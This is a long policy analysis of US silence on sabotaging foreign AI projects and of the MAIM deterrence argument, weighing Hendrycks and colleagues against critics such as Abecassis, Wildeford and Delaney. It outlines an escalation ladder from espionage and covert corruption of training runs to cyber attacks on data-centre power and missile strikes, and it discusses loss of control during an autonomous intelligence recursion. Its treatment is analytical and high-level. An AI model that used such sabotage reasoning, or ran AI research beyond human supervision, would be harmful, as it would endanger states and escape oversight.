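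The agencies may also get better tools. The House Intelligence Committee has approved a 2027 bill that would spend significantly more on frontier AI models for intelligence collection and cyber operations, according to ExecutiveGov. The agencies could use these models against many kinds of target, so the funding is weak evidence of whether AI laboratories are among them.

### The Super Intelligence Force

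On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. Clayton, a former Wall Street lawyer and federal prosecutor who had become director in August, now also leads a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Five days before giving him the role, Trump had ordered government agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents (STL.News, *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy*, 2026). The task force's name is therefore misleading, since American officials have usually used the term to mean AI in general since then.

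The other leaders Trump named are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. None of them runs cyber operations. Clayton oversees the agencies that would watch Chinese laboratories, but sabotage would more likely be carried out by Cyber Command and the CIA, which have their own chiefs.

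The task force's work is mainly domestic. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and what the federal government should do about them. Its charter also covers the reporting of breaches, hacks and other incidents, and ways to improve the federal response under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. At its first meeting, later in October, the task force outlined a plan to carry out a voluntary safety accord that leading American technology companies had signed. It also commissioned a study of AI risks and set up committees.

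Clayton talks about rivals mostly in terms of staying ahead. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He argued that being first would make it easier to deal with the risks, particularly those from adversaries. After the October meeting he told CNBC that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea all had significant technical capability and that "we need to stay ahead of them", according to Frudd, a reporter for The Epoch Times. He proposed hardening American infrastructure against the threat. In these remarks, he did not say what he would recommend if staying ahead failed and a Chinese laboratory was about to take the lead.

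### Talking to Beijing

At the first formal US-China talks on AI, held in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to four participants who spoke to the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at breaking into computer systems, alarmed both governments.

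When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for their governments to tell each other about AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, while the Chinese State Council said it would be in November, according to the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Within days, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI.

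By early November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying that the dialogue was established and that the two countries were still setting up the incident channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. He also expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It is unclear whether the formal session due by November took place or whether the channel works yet.

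Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to handle mainly accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country could trigger a notification. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents and then agree on how serious an incident must be to require notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI-driven cyber attack that shuts down a hospital.

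Sabotage of an AI laboratory is not on this list, but Chinese officials whose largest training run had failed without explanation might still use the channel to ask whether the Americans were responsible. If they were, an American official would have to admit a secret operation, lie about it or refuse to answer. A lie that came out later would make the channel much less useful in a real accident. The dialogue also lets Washington discuss red lines in private, as Barnett and Scher recommend.

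### What the silence could mean

The US government has said nothing about sabotaging foreign AI. It may have no policy, it may have a secret one, or it may be leaving the question open on purpose, as American presidents have long done over whether they would fight for Taiwan. It is hard to tell which from the absence of a public threat alone, because officials would not announce a covert programme.

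| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | Officials contradict each other when asked, and internal plans deal with a Chinese lead only through competition and defence | Orders or budgets for preparing operations against AI laboratories |
| Secret policy | A leaked directive or presidential finding, or the discovery of American tools in a Chinese laboratory that were built for damage and not just for spying | Sworn testimony from former officials, with access to such secrets, that nobody had approved one |
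| Deliberate ambiguity | Officials in different departments decline to rule sabotage out in much the same words, or warn Beijing privately | A clear public promise not to do it, or internal records showing that nobody had considered what to tell Beijing |

The most likely explanation for now is that Washington has no settled policy. By May the Commerce Department had approved tens of thousands of chips for Alibaba, and in September the NSA named the company as a malicious extractor of American technology. Bessent has complained publicly that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict exports of certain Nvidia chips to China. An administration with a firm plan to stop Chinese AI would probably have decided first whether to sell China chips.

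A secret policy remains possible, and the public might not hear of it for years. Obama's order to draw up a list of potential cyber targets became public only through a leak. Biden's memorandum has a classified annex on countering adversaries' use of AI, although "use" may refer to weapons or hacking tools rather than the training of models. Some agency may also have prepared options that no president has adopted.

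There is less evidence that Washington is being deliberately ambiguous. Deliberate ambiguity works only if the other side notices that something is being left unsaid. Chinese leaders have decades of American statements and arms sales to interpret on Taiwan, but on AI they have a cyber strategy that puts adversaries "on notice" in general terms and does not mention their laboratories.

More evidence may come early in 2027. The Pentagon committee and Clayton's task force are both due to report around the end of January, just after Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Democrats have promised to investigate the administration's chip exports, and they could have Clayton testify under oath about what he would advise if China were about to pull ahead in AI.

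## The argument that mutual sabotage deters a race to superintelligence

US officials have said nothing in public about sabotaging foreign AI projects, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the prospect of sabotage could stop a dangerous race. Any state bidding for AI dominance must, on this view, expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Three Americans wrote it: Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

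In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, a podcast interview (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks argued against an alternative to MAIM in which the United States would extend its lead through a new Manhattan Project, build superintelligence first and then dictate terms to everyone else. He thought the American lead was too small to rely on. He also thought the project would be impossible to hide, because satellites would spot an enormous data centre in the desert and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers vanished. American developers are ahead, so MAIM's threat of sabotage applies to the United States as much as to China.

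### The four premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. A rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival, whether or not the rival can control it.
2. States act against threats to their survival when they are able to.
3. They are able to in this case, because large AI projects are easy to spy on and to sabotage.
4. Each state therefore expects others to stop its bid for dominance, and so it holds back.

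The first premise, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, is that a state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it and be able to overpower its rivals, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. A government can accept this without deciding whether anyone could control such a system. If the state does keep control, the main worry is that it could remove a rival's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Hendrycks gives the examples of AI that finds submarines and mobile missile launchers, and of AI research that yields a working missile defence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example.

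But the United States and China are only months apart, and a lead that short does not normally threaten anyone's survival. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that it could if AI systems carried out AI research entirely on their own, with each generation designing the next, a process it calls an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks asks listeners to imagine a company with about 200 researchers that acquires 100,000 AI ones, each working at 100 times human speed. Progress would not speed up in proportion, because the copies would have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments, but even a much smaller acceleration could turn a short lead into one that no rival could close. The paper also presents the recursion as the stage when loss of control is the greatest concern, since people would be supervising very little of the work.

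Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of the argument for general readers, illustrates the second premise with a scenario in which China is on the verge of a recursion. The United States, fearing for its survival, threatens cyber attacks on Chinese data centres. The article predicts that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would respond in the same way to an American project. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little persuading, because spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it is already their job. That explains why a president would have these options, but whether he would use them depends on leaders coming to see superintelligence as a matter of survival. An administration that licensed hundreds of thousands of AI chips for sale to Chinese companies had evidently not reached that view.

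The third premise rests on the size and fragility of the industry. Advanced training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips has few alternatives if one link breaks. A company could fix some of this, but only slowly, and doing so would set it back against competitors. The authors are most confident about American companies, which they know best. They say less about how easily American operators could get into Chinese companies, which may be much harder.

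If the first three premises are right, the fourth needs no treaty, because governments only have to recognise the position they are in. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which recommends deterrence and cooperation as alternatives to racing, points out that both sides slow down under mutual deterrence. This would be a large advantage over a race, in which each side speeds up because the other does. The step from "rivals will try to stop us" to "we should hold back" is still the least secure part of the argument because, as critics have objected, a determined government might hide the project or hurry instead.

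### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange a state's options in order of severity, and call any attack on a rival's AI project a "maiming attack".

The lowest rung is espionage, which intelligence agencies use to find out how far the rival has got and which parts of its project matter most. Hendrycks calls the United States "basically an open book" to China in this respect, and wants American agencies to get better at spying on foreign projects. Governments expect each other to spy, and every higher rung depends on espionage, because a state that cannot see a project cannot judge the danger or find a target.

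The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers interfere with the data, the software or the training process so that the finished model performs poorly. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares this with Stuxnet, the cyber attack that damaged Iran's enrichment equipment while hiding the cause. Training runs often disappoint even without interference, so the developers may blame themselves. This makes a diplomatic crisis less likely, but it also weakens the warning. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a target need not know who was responsible, since the risk of sabotage discourages investment regardless of its source. That seems right, but only if the target suspects sabotage, because a laboratory that thinks it has found a bug will fix it and start again.

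The third rung is an overt cyber attack, for instance on a data centre's cooling or on the power station that supplies it. The damage is obvious, and the project stops until engineers repair it. The victim will understand that somebody meant to stop the project. An attack that did serious physical damage could also count as a use of force.

The next step up is physical strikes on data centres. The paper treats these as a last resort and probably unnecessary, and Hendrycks called them "pretty needless" in the interview, since a cyber attack on the power supply could have the same effect. The possibility of a strike still matters to the argument, because even a data centre with excellent computer security is exposed to missiles. At the top, states might turn to wider hostilities or threaten things unrelated to AI, with the aim of punishing the country rather than stopping the project.

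An escalation ladder gives a government options between ignoring a rival's project and bombing it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a state would use the lower rungs to show its growing alarm and its willingness to go further. The rival could then change course, for example by giving up an intelligence recursion in favour of slower methods. If it instead continued and fortified the project, its intentions would be much clearer, and harsher action would be easier to justify. Climbing the ladder takes time, and Hendrycks and Khoja assume that a recursion would need months or years to produce superintelligence, which some critics dispute.

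### Keeping the balance stable

Hendrycks and colleagues believe the standoff would arise without anyone designing it but would need upkeep. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a critical essay in AI Frontiers, also emphasises this point in its account of their argument. Hendrycks and colleagues take as their model the later Cold War, when the superpowers deliberately stayed vulnerable in some ways. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, both sides limited their missile defences, because a country that could shield itself from retaliation might be tempted to strike first.

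They first recommend a larger stock of cyber options. A government with only one way to hack a rival's project may find that it no longer works when it is needed, and would then have to choose between a missile strike and letting the project continue. *Against racing to AGI* describes this outcome as "a dangerously unstable situation" in which projects are highly resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, and only the threat of missiles remains. A wider range of cyber tools would postpone that choice and let a state do damage in proportion to the danger.

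The second measure is to explain the escalation ladder to the other side in advance. If Chinese commanders saw the power fail at a major data centre, they might think a general war had begun, particularly because American cyber operations in Iran and Venezuela accompanied armed attacks. They would be less likely to make that mistake if both governments already understood that a dangerous AI project could provoke a limited attack on that project. The authors want each side's readiness to act to be common knowledge. A government could reveal its readiness without disclosing the weaknesses it planned to exploit.

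Third, they would build large data centres far from cities. Hendrycks takes the idea from nuclear planning, in which strategists came to prefer aiming at military bases over cities. A power station that supplies only a remote data centre can fail without cutting off homes and hospitals, so remote sites would limit the harm if deterrence failed. Remote sites would also strengthen deterrence by making an attack easier to contemplate, since a threat is more believable when carrying it out would not kill thousands of bystanders.

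The fourth measure is inspection. Most data centres run ordinary services, and a nervous government relying on spies alone might attack one of those by mistake. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage could give states a reason to let each other inspect their facilities. It cites as a precedent the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights over members' territory. For AI, it proposes ways to check where chips are, and eventually AI inspectors that would examine a facility's code on site and report only whether it complied with agreed limits. They would be less likely than human inspectors to come away with trade secrets, though the paper acknowledges that the idea is speculative.

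One demand underlies all four, and an American president would find it very awkward. Both countries would have to leave their leading projects open to attack by the other. Barnett and Scher say security would have to be strong enough to keep models away from non-state groups but weak enough for rival governments to see in and interfere. The Center for AI Safety wants developers to guard model weights like classified intelligence, so that terrorists cannot get them. Hendrycks, however, does not want companies to attempt security that would keep out a superpower. He thinks they would need many years, would lose much of their workforce and would make the standoff less stable. Congress took the opposite course when it asked the NSA for guidance on protecting American AI.

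Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect the balance to last for ever. They hope it would give governments time to agree on a slow recursion under international supervision, with the benefits shared. They argue that deterrence would help bring about that agreement, because wary rivals will not accept a halt unless they can detect cheating and stop it.

### Description, prediction and policy

MAIM's supporters make three different claims under the same name, and each needs its own evidence.

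The first claim, that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, is hard to defend in its strong form. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that sabotaging a dangerous project would be relatively easy, but even if that is true, it shows only that the means exist. Deterrence also requires that someone hold back for fear of attack, and there is little sign of this. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. Two weeks after the paper came out, Hendrycks was more cautious in the interview with Frazier and colleagues, saying that he was describing "where the world might be at later" and that he did not think the idea was on China's radar.

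The second is a prediction that states will threaten or carry out sabotage once they understand what is at stake. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), an online post presenting the paper, says that states "may preventively sabotage" competing projects, whereas the paper's April 2025 text says that they may *threaten* to. The difference matters because if the threats work, there will be little sabotage to observe. If sabotage becomes common, states are evidently not being deterred, although the attacks might still hold the projects back. The prediction is plausible for a project that its rivals agree is close to superintelligence, but much less so for the gradual progress of the past few years.

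The third claim is that the United States should adopt MAIM as policy. In the questions and answers attached to their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues deny advocating attacks. Yet the Time article urges Washington to "make clear" that destabilising rival projects will provoke retaliation, and to expand its capacity for cyber attack. The director of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of Hendrycks's organisation, goes further in its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, calling the paper "not a theoretical exercise" and asking policymakers to act on it.

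A person can consistently recommend a threat and hope that nobody ever carries it out, as supporters of nuclear deterrence do. But predicting that states will sabotage each other's AI projects is different from recommending that the United States threaten to do so. Someone who expects sabotage might conclude that Washington should try to prevent it by treaty. It is also possible to think that no such standoff exists today and want the United States to create one.

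### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Hendrycks says he chose the name MAIM mostly as an allusion to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering devastating retaliation. The two arrangements differ on almost every important point.

| | Nuclear MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What it is meant to deter | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance |
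| What the offender would lose | Its cities and much of its population | Its AI project |
| When the other side acts | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the balance depends on | Weapons that can survive a first strike | Projects that rivals can watch and damage |
| How surely the threat would do its work | Almost certainly, if leaders gave the order | Uncertain, because it depends on access, timing and the speed of repairs |
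| How visible the offence is | Unmistakable | Hard to see from outside, and gradual |
| How long it has to last | Indefinitely | Some years, until a verified agreement replaces it |

MAD is deterrence by punishment, whereas MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial. A Soviet leader considering an attack knew that American missiles in submarines would survive it and could then destroy Soviet cities.

The argument relies on denial for good reason. On its first premise, a state that already controlled superintelligence might be able to block a nuclear reply, so threatening its population would no longer restrain it. A threat against the project is also much easier for a leader to make, because carrying it out would not mean killing millions of people over something a laboratory had done. The threatening state doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike, or even an AI project of its own. Russia,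 for example, has little chance of reaching superintelligence first, but it could still try to sabotage whoever was about to.

Deterrence by denial, which here means threatening to stop a rival's project, has to work nearly every time. Suppose a government values superintelligence at 100 times the cost of trying to build it. On average the attempt is worth making unless the chance of being stopped exceeds 99%. Nuclear deterrence requires much less certainty. If the harm from retaliation would be 100 times what an attacker could gain, a chance of retaliation just over 1% is enough to make the attack not worth it. Defenders of the argument can reply that a government afraid of losing control of its own creation would value success less, and that protecting the project against sabotage would make it much more expensive. Both points lower the necessary chance of stopping the project, though perhaps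 not by enough to make a mediocre capability for sabotage a strong deterrent.

Visibility matters for the same reason. Nobody could overlook a nuclear attack, whereas a recursion would begin inside a company's computers and might look from outside like a period of heavy but ordinary computer use. The Cold War rivals also had decades to learn each other's habits. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth argues that the period was stable because rational players met round after round. He thinks the AI race is closer to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and either may lose control. The ladder is the best answer to this problem that the deterrence argument offers, because small early confrontations would give both sides some practice before a large one.

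Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme are a closer parallel than MAD. They call these efforts pre-emption, although an attack on a project still years from completion would usually count as preventive. They defend the stronger word by arguing that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could itself be an act of war. Iran fits well as a model of denial, because the United States targeted the programme itself, first with the Stuxnet cyberattack and later by bombing nuclear sites in 2025. But Iran went on enriching uranium after Stuxnet and kept rebuilding its programme.

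## The argument that the threat would not hold

Critics responded to *Superintelligence Strategy* within weeks. In April 2025, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence effective. Nine days later, David Abecassis assessed MAIM against general research on deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Hendrycks and Khoja replied to both in September 2025, and several later papers bear on the points their reply left open.

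Abecassis agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that states will not sit idle while a rival builds superintelligence. But he doubts that threats of sabotage would restrain anyone, because a deterrent threat has to meet seven conditions:

1. The rival cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line.
2. The threatening state can see when the rival crosses it.
3. The threatening state can explain the line clearly.
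4. The rival believes that the threatening state is able to act.
5. The rival believes that it is willing to act.
6. The threatened loss outweighs what the rival hopes to gain.
7. The rival's leaders respond to costs and benefits.

In his view MAIM falls short mainly on the first three, because nobody has described a red line that is both safe and visible. He also doubts the fourth and sixth, since sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it. He thinks MAIM may or may not meet the fifth and seventh.

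### Where to draw the red line

Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at an intelligence recursion. Abecassis objects that this is the last possible moment to react. A company could also approach it gradually, with each new model doing a little more of the research. A government could not easily forbid only the dangerous skills, because a model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too. Developers often fail to predict what their own models will be able to do, and they keep improving the models after the main training run. A foreign intelligence agency would have to track these changes from outside the company.

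Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AIs designing its successors without human help is a specific enough activity to forbid. They add that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyber attack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives a similar example in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Russia does not know exactly which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably intrude more often if it knew that nobody would shoot.

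These examples show that a red line can deter without being exact. But they involve events that both sides notice immediately, such as a blackout or an aircraft over the border, so they are much weaker evidence about gradual AI progress. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the early stages of self-reinforcing AI progress are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. Hendrycks and Khoja would not call this a recursion, which they define as fully autonomous research. But if developers are already approaching the line and no major US policy document mentions it, Chinese leaders have little reason to think that Washington has drawn one.

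The speed of a recursion matters as well. Abecassis worries that it could finish before a rival had identified it and responded. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it taking months or years, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage. Delaney points out that a slow recursion is a problem for their argument too, because it might never give the leader a decisive advantage. MAIM depends on a recursion being slow enough to interrupt but fast enough to frighten a rival. Neither side can settle the factual question of how fast it would be, because nobody has seen one yet.

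Abecassis also finds the plan for inspections circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state needs to see a violation before it can threaten to punish it, and it might not see any without inspections. It could instead threaten something unrelated to AI until the rival opened its data centres, but governments tend to resist that kind of blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to start with each country's own spies and hackers and grow into a verification system. This avoids the circularity if spies can see enough at the start, which Jason Ross Arnold doubts in his AI Frontiers essay on visibility.

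Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Outsiders can watch factories and buildings more easily than they can judge a model's abilities, and they would have more time to react. But such a line would also prevent or delay a great deal of useful AI. It would apply to American companies too, which are ahead, so a president who wanted China to accept it would have to hold them back first. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier lines, provided that inspections can support them. The two sides are closer on this than the titles of their essays suggest, although Abecassis wants to prevent advanced AI altogether, while Hendrycks and Khoja want to prevent a reckless way of developing it.

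### Whether defiance costs more than obedience

A government that obeys a threat to sabotage its AI project gives up the project, and one that disobeys loses it if the sabotage succeeds. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organisation, concluded from this that even a credible threat might not deter, since the government's loss is "essentially the same" in both cases. A government that defies the threat risks wasting the money it spends in the meantime, but it keeps some chance of success.

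Abecassis thinks that chance would be considerable. Engineers monitor a training run closely and save copies of their work, so they could notice a problem and go back to an earlier version. He has also watched tabletop exercises in which players represent the American and Chinese governments. They often sabotage each other's AI projects, which slows progress, but he has not yet seen even unrestricted hacking or missile strikes stop it. He admits that this is a small sample, and what players do in a game is weak evidence of what hackers could do to a real data centre. He argues that if sabotage only delays AI projects, a threat strong enough to deter would have to cover things other than AI. That would be deterrence by punishment, with a much higher risk of war.

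Hendrycks and Khoja respond that their proposals would be useful even against a government determined to continue. Such a government would have to divert money from research to protection, its defiance would reveal its intentions, and it could still avoid sabotage by choosing a slower method than a recursion.

The last point is their best answer to Rehman. A Chinese laboratory that could go on developing AI under human direction would lose much less by obeying than one that had to close. The other two points support using sabotage to slow a rival that deterrence has failed to stop. That may be worth doing, but it is less than the name "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" implies. They also say that no state would in practice pursue dominance at all costs if it expected such a response, which is what their critics doubt.

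Abecassis concedes that leaders often dislike risk, and that a high chance of losing an enormous investment might put them off even if the gamble looked good on average. But fear could also push them to go ahead, and governments don't make all the decisions. Governments may let private companies carry on because they are afraid that interfering would lose them the lead. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, similarly notes that a threat may have to influence companies whose interests differ from their government's.

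Lonergan considers it harder to deter a state from developing superintelligence than from using AI in a particular way. The state making the threat would have to describe a technology that does not exist yet and find reliable signs that a rival was close to it. If everyone expected superintelligence to bring a huge advantage, perhaps no threat would be large enough to dissuade them. She allows that threatening a rival's energy supply, data centres or access to chips might influence its choices.

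*Against racing to AGI* describes a further limit on deterrence, which better hacking would not remove. Algorithms and chips keep improving even if nobody is allowed to run the largest project, so developers will eventually be able to do with modest equipment what now takes a giant data centre. Deterrence could slow frontier AI for a while but is unlikely to halt it for good. Hendrycks and Khoja concede this, since they regard MAIM as temporary.

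### What the nuclear comparison leaves out

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made mutual assured destruction work. Each side could recognise a nuclear attack, see it coming and tell who had launched it. The victim's weapons would survive and would almost certainly get through. The weapons did not launch themselves, and both governments understood all of this. Wildeford and Delaney find each feature missing or doubtful in the case of AI.

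Hendrycks and Khoja object that MAIM should not be judged by the standards of retaliation. Sabotaging a project before it succeeds requires neither weapons that could survive an attack nor proof of who was responsible.

They are right about both those features, but the objections about red lines, visibility, whether an attack would succeed and mutual understanding remain. A denial threat depends on all four at least as much as nuclear deterrence did. In a comment under the article by Wildeford and Delaney, a defender of MAIM agreed that limited visibility and uncertain results make it less stable than the nuclear balance. The commenter thought these problems were minor while security was poor and there were few frontier data centres, but that governments would eventually have to deal with them.

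*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts part of the nuclear comparison into a formula. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the probability of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can be used, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the fixed cost of the attempt. Suppose that D is 1,000 and I is 10. An attacker with a 90% chance of success needs a prize worth about 122, but an attacker with a 10% chance needs one worth 9,100. Submarines and mobile missiles keep π low, which makes attacking a terrible bet.

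On the paper's assumptions, the loser of a race to AGI has no such second strike, because a winner that controlled its AI would dominate in every field. If the winner failed to control it, the loser would share the disaster. A state whose sabotage failed or came too late would therefore have no further threat to make. This does not refute MAIM, in which the sabotage comes before anyone has won.

### Deterring the saboteur

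Wildeford and Delaney's strongest objection is that a country could deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. In 2018 the first Trump administration's nuclear posture review said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyber attack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader considering an attack on an American data centre might therefore decide that nuclear war was a worse risk than American domination. An American president would have to make a similar calculation, because China has nuclear weapons too.

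Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is aggressive, and that sabotaging it would be self-defence. They accept that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect this to change as security officials grasp the danger. Mutual assured destruction, too, would have sounded absurd in 1930. This might explain how a government could justify an attack to its own citizens and allies, but not why the victim wouldn't hit back. Chinese leaders are unlikely to accept an American claim that attacking China is self-defence.

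MAIM's proponents credit a vague threat of nuclear retaliation with protecting the American power grid from cyber attack. That example helps their critics. The Trump administration also counts data centres as critical infrastructure, so the same threat may protect AI projects from the sabotage on which MAIM relies.

The United States could go further and reject mutual vulnerability. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which it would promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI industry, strengthen its data centres and hide its projects' progress. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, proposes a milder version. The United States would commit itself to particular responses, such as sanctions, if another state stole model weights or attacked American AI infrastructure.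 It would give officials a detailed, largely secret plan and warn adversaries in a shorter, vaguer public statement. If the United States adopted this policy and also threatened Chinese laboratories, it would be asking China to accept a vulnerability that it refused to accept itself.

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues took a middle position. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something "ostensibly harmless", and they are unsure whether cyber attacks would work. However, they think either country might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. This would be especially likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very rapidly. So the threat becomes more believable as the evidence of danger becomes clearer, but by then there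 may be little time to carry it out.

### When only missiles are left

Successful defence against hackers could make MAIM more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that security at large, possibly state-backed projects will improve greatly, partly because developers could use many AI systems to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Better surveillance could make it harder for insiders to damage a project secretly. If these defences worked, the threat of sabotage would depend entirely on missiles.

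A missile threat is more dangerous than a threat of cyber sabotage, and harder to believe. A covert cyber operation leaves the other side room to avoid a confrontation, but few leaders would bomb a nuclear power because of what one of its companies was computing. The target would know this and might ignore the threat. *Against racing to AGI* also describes how a missile strike could happen by mistake. One country starts to hide its best work, and the other becomes convinced that the world's most advanced system is training at a particular site. The second country might consider firing at that site to keep its threat credible, even though it could be wrong about what is there.

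This could happen even if some projects are insecure, because a single rival that lacks the skill to hack a well-protected project might see missiles as its only choice.

Hendrycks and Khoja rely on good defences being slow and costly to build, and they want governments to avoid any that look like a drastic escalation. This may hold for the next few years, but it requires companies and governments to keep accepting a weakness that they have strong reasons to fix. The outcome also depends on how AI changes cyber security. Rendall and colleagues note that AI could improve it but is also a potent tool for undermining it, and it is unclear which effect will be greater.

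More generally, Hendrycks and Khoja say that many complaints about MAIM are really complaints about a race to superintelligence. Poor information and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack each other even if nobody had proposed deterrence. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that states would be at peace without deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* accepts the point and does not reject deterrence, on the grounds that a race could also lead to nuclear escalation and that it is unclear which risk is larger. But Hendrycks and Khoja's reply does not settle whether threatening China would reduce the danger, which an official needs to know before deciding whether to make the threat.

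### Delaney's estimate

In his essay, Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and estimates the odds of each, assuming the claims before it are true. He assumes that the United States is ahead and that China is the saboteur, though he says similar reasoning could apply if the roles were reversed.

| Claim | Odds | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | About 70% | A small lead could grow quickly once AI does AI research | Even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable China's nuclear weapons |
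| China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | About 60% | China would not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty | China may fear retaliation, or expect to catch up or steal the model |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% | American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | Work might continue in protected or scattered data centres, or Washington might think China was bluffing |

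Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%. The exact number matters little, because Delaney bases it on judgement, not data, but the calculation shows that the argument depends on all three claims being true. Someone who gave each claim an 80% chance would still get only about 51%. Delaney's estimate also includes cases in which China has to carry out the sabotage, so the chance that threats alone would hold back an American project is lower.

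The odds could be quite different for an American threat against a Chinese project. American developers are ahead, so Washington has less reason to expect China alone to have superintelligence. Delaney's third claim also relies partly on pressure from American voters, and Chinese leaders face no comparable elections.

Delaney draws two separate conclusions from the claims. The first is descriptive: sabotage, or the threat of it, will prevent the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The second is normative: the United States and China should develop AI slowly together under that threat, because this is the safest likely path. Delaney thinks the case for the second depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much one minds sharing the future with China. He recommends research on verification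 whichever conclusion one reaches.

Reassurance might reduce the need for threats. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which it calls "trampling" them. One possible method Delaney mentions is to write into the rules of American AI systems that they must not help to overthrow foreign governments. But he doubts that any promise made now would bind a country that later became too strong for anyone to resist. Hendrycks and Khoja are equally sceptical, so rivals would probably need to be able to check any reassurance for themselves.

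The remaining disagreements are mainly about three questions of fact. The sceptics think sabotage would only delay a project, while Hendrycks and Khoja think it could stop one, or at least slow it enough to matter. The two sides also disagree about whether a government could recognise a dangerous project in time to act, and whether the rival would expect an attack and fear it enough to hold back.

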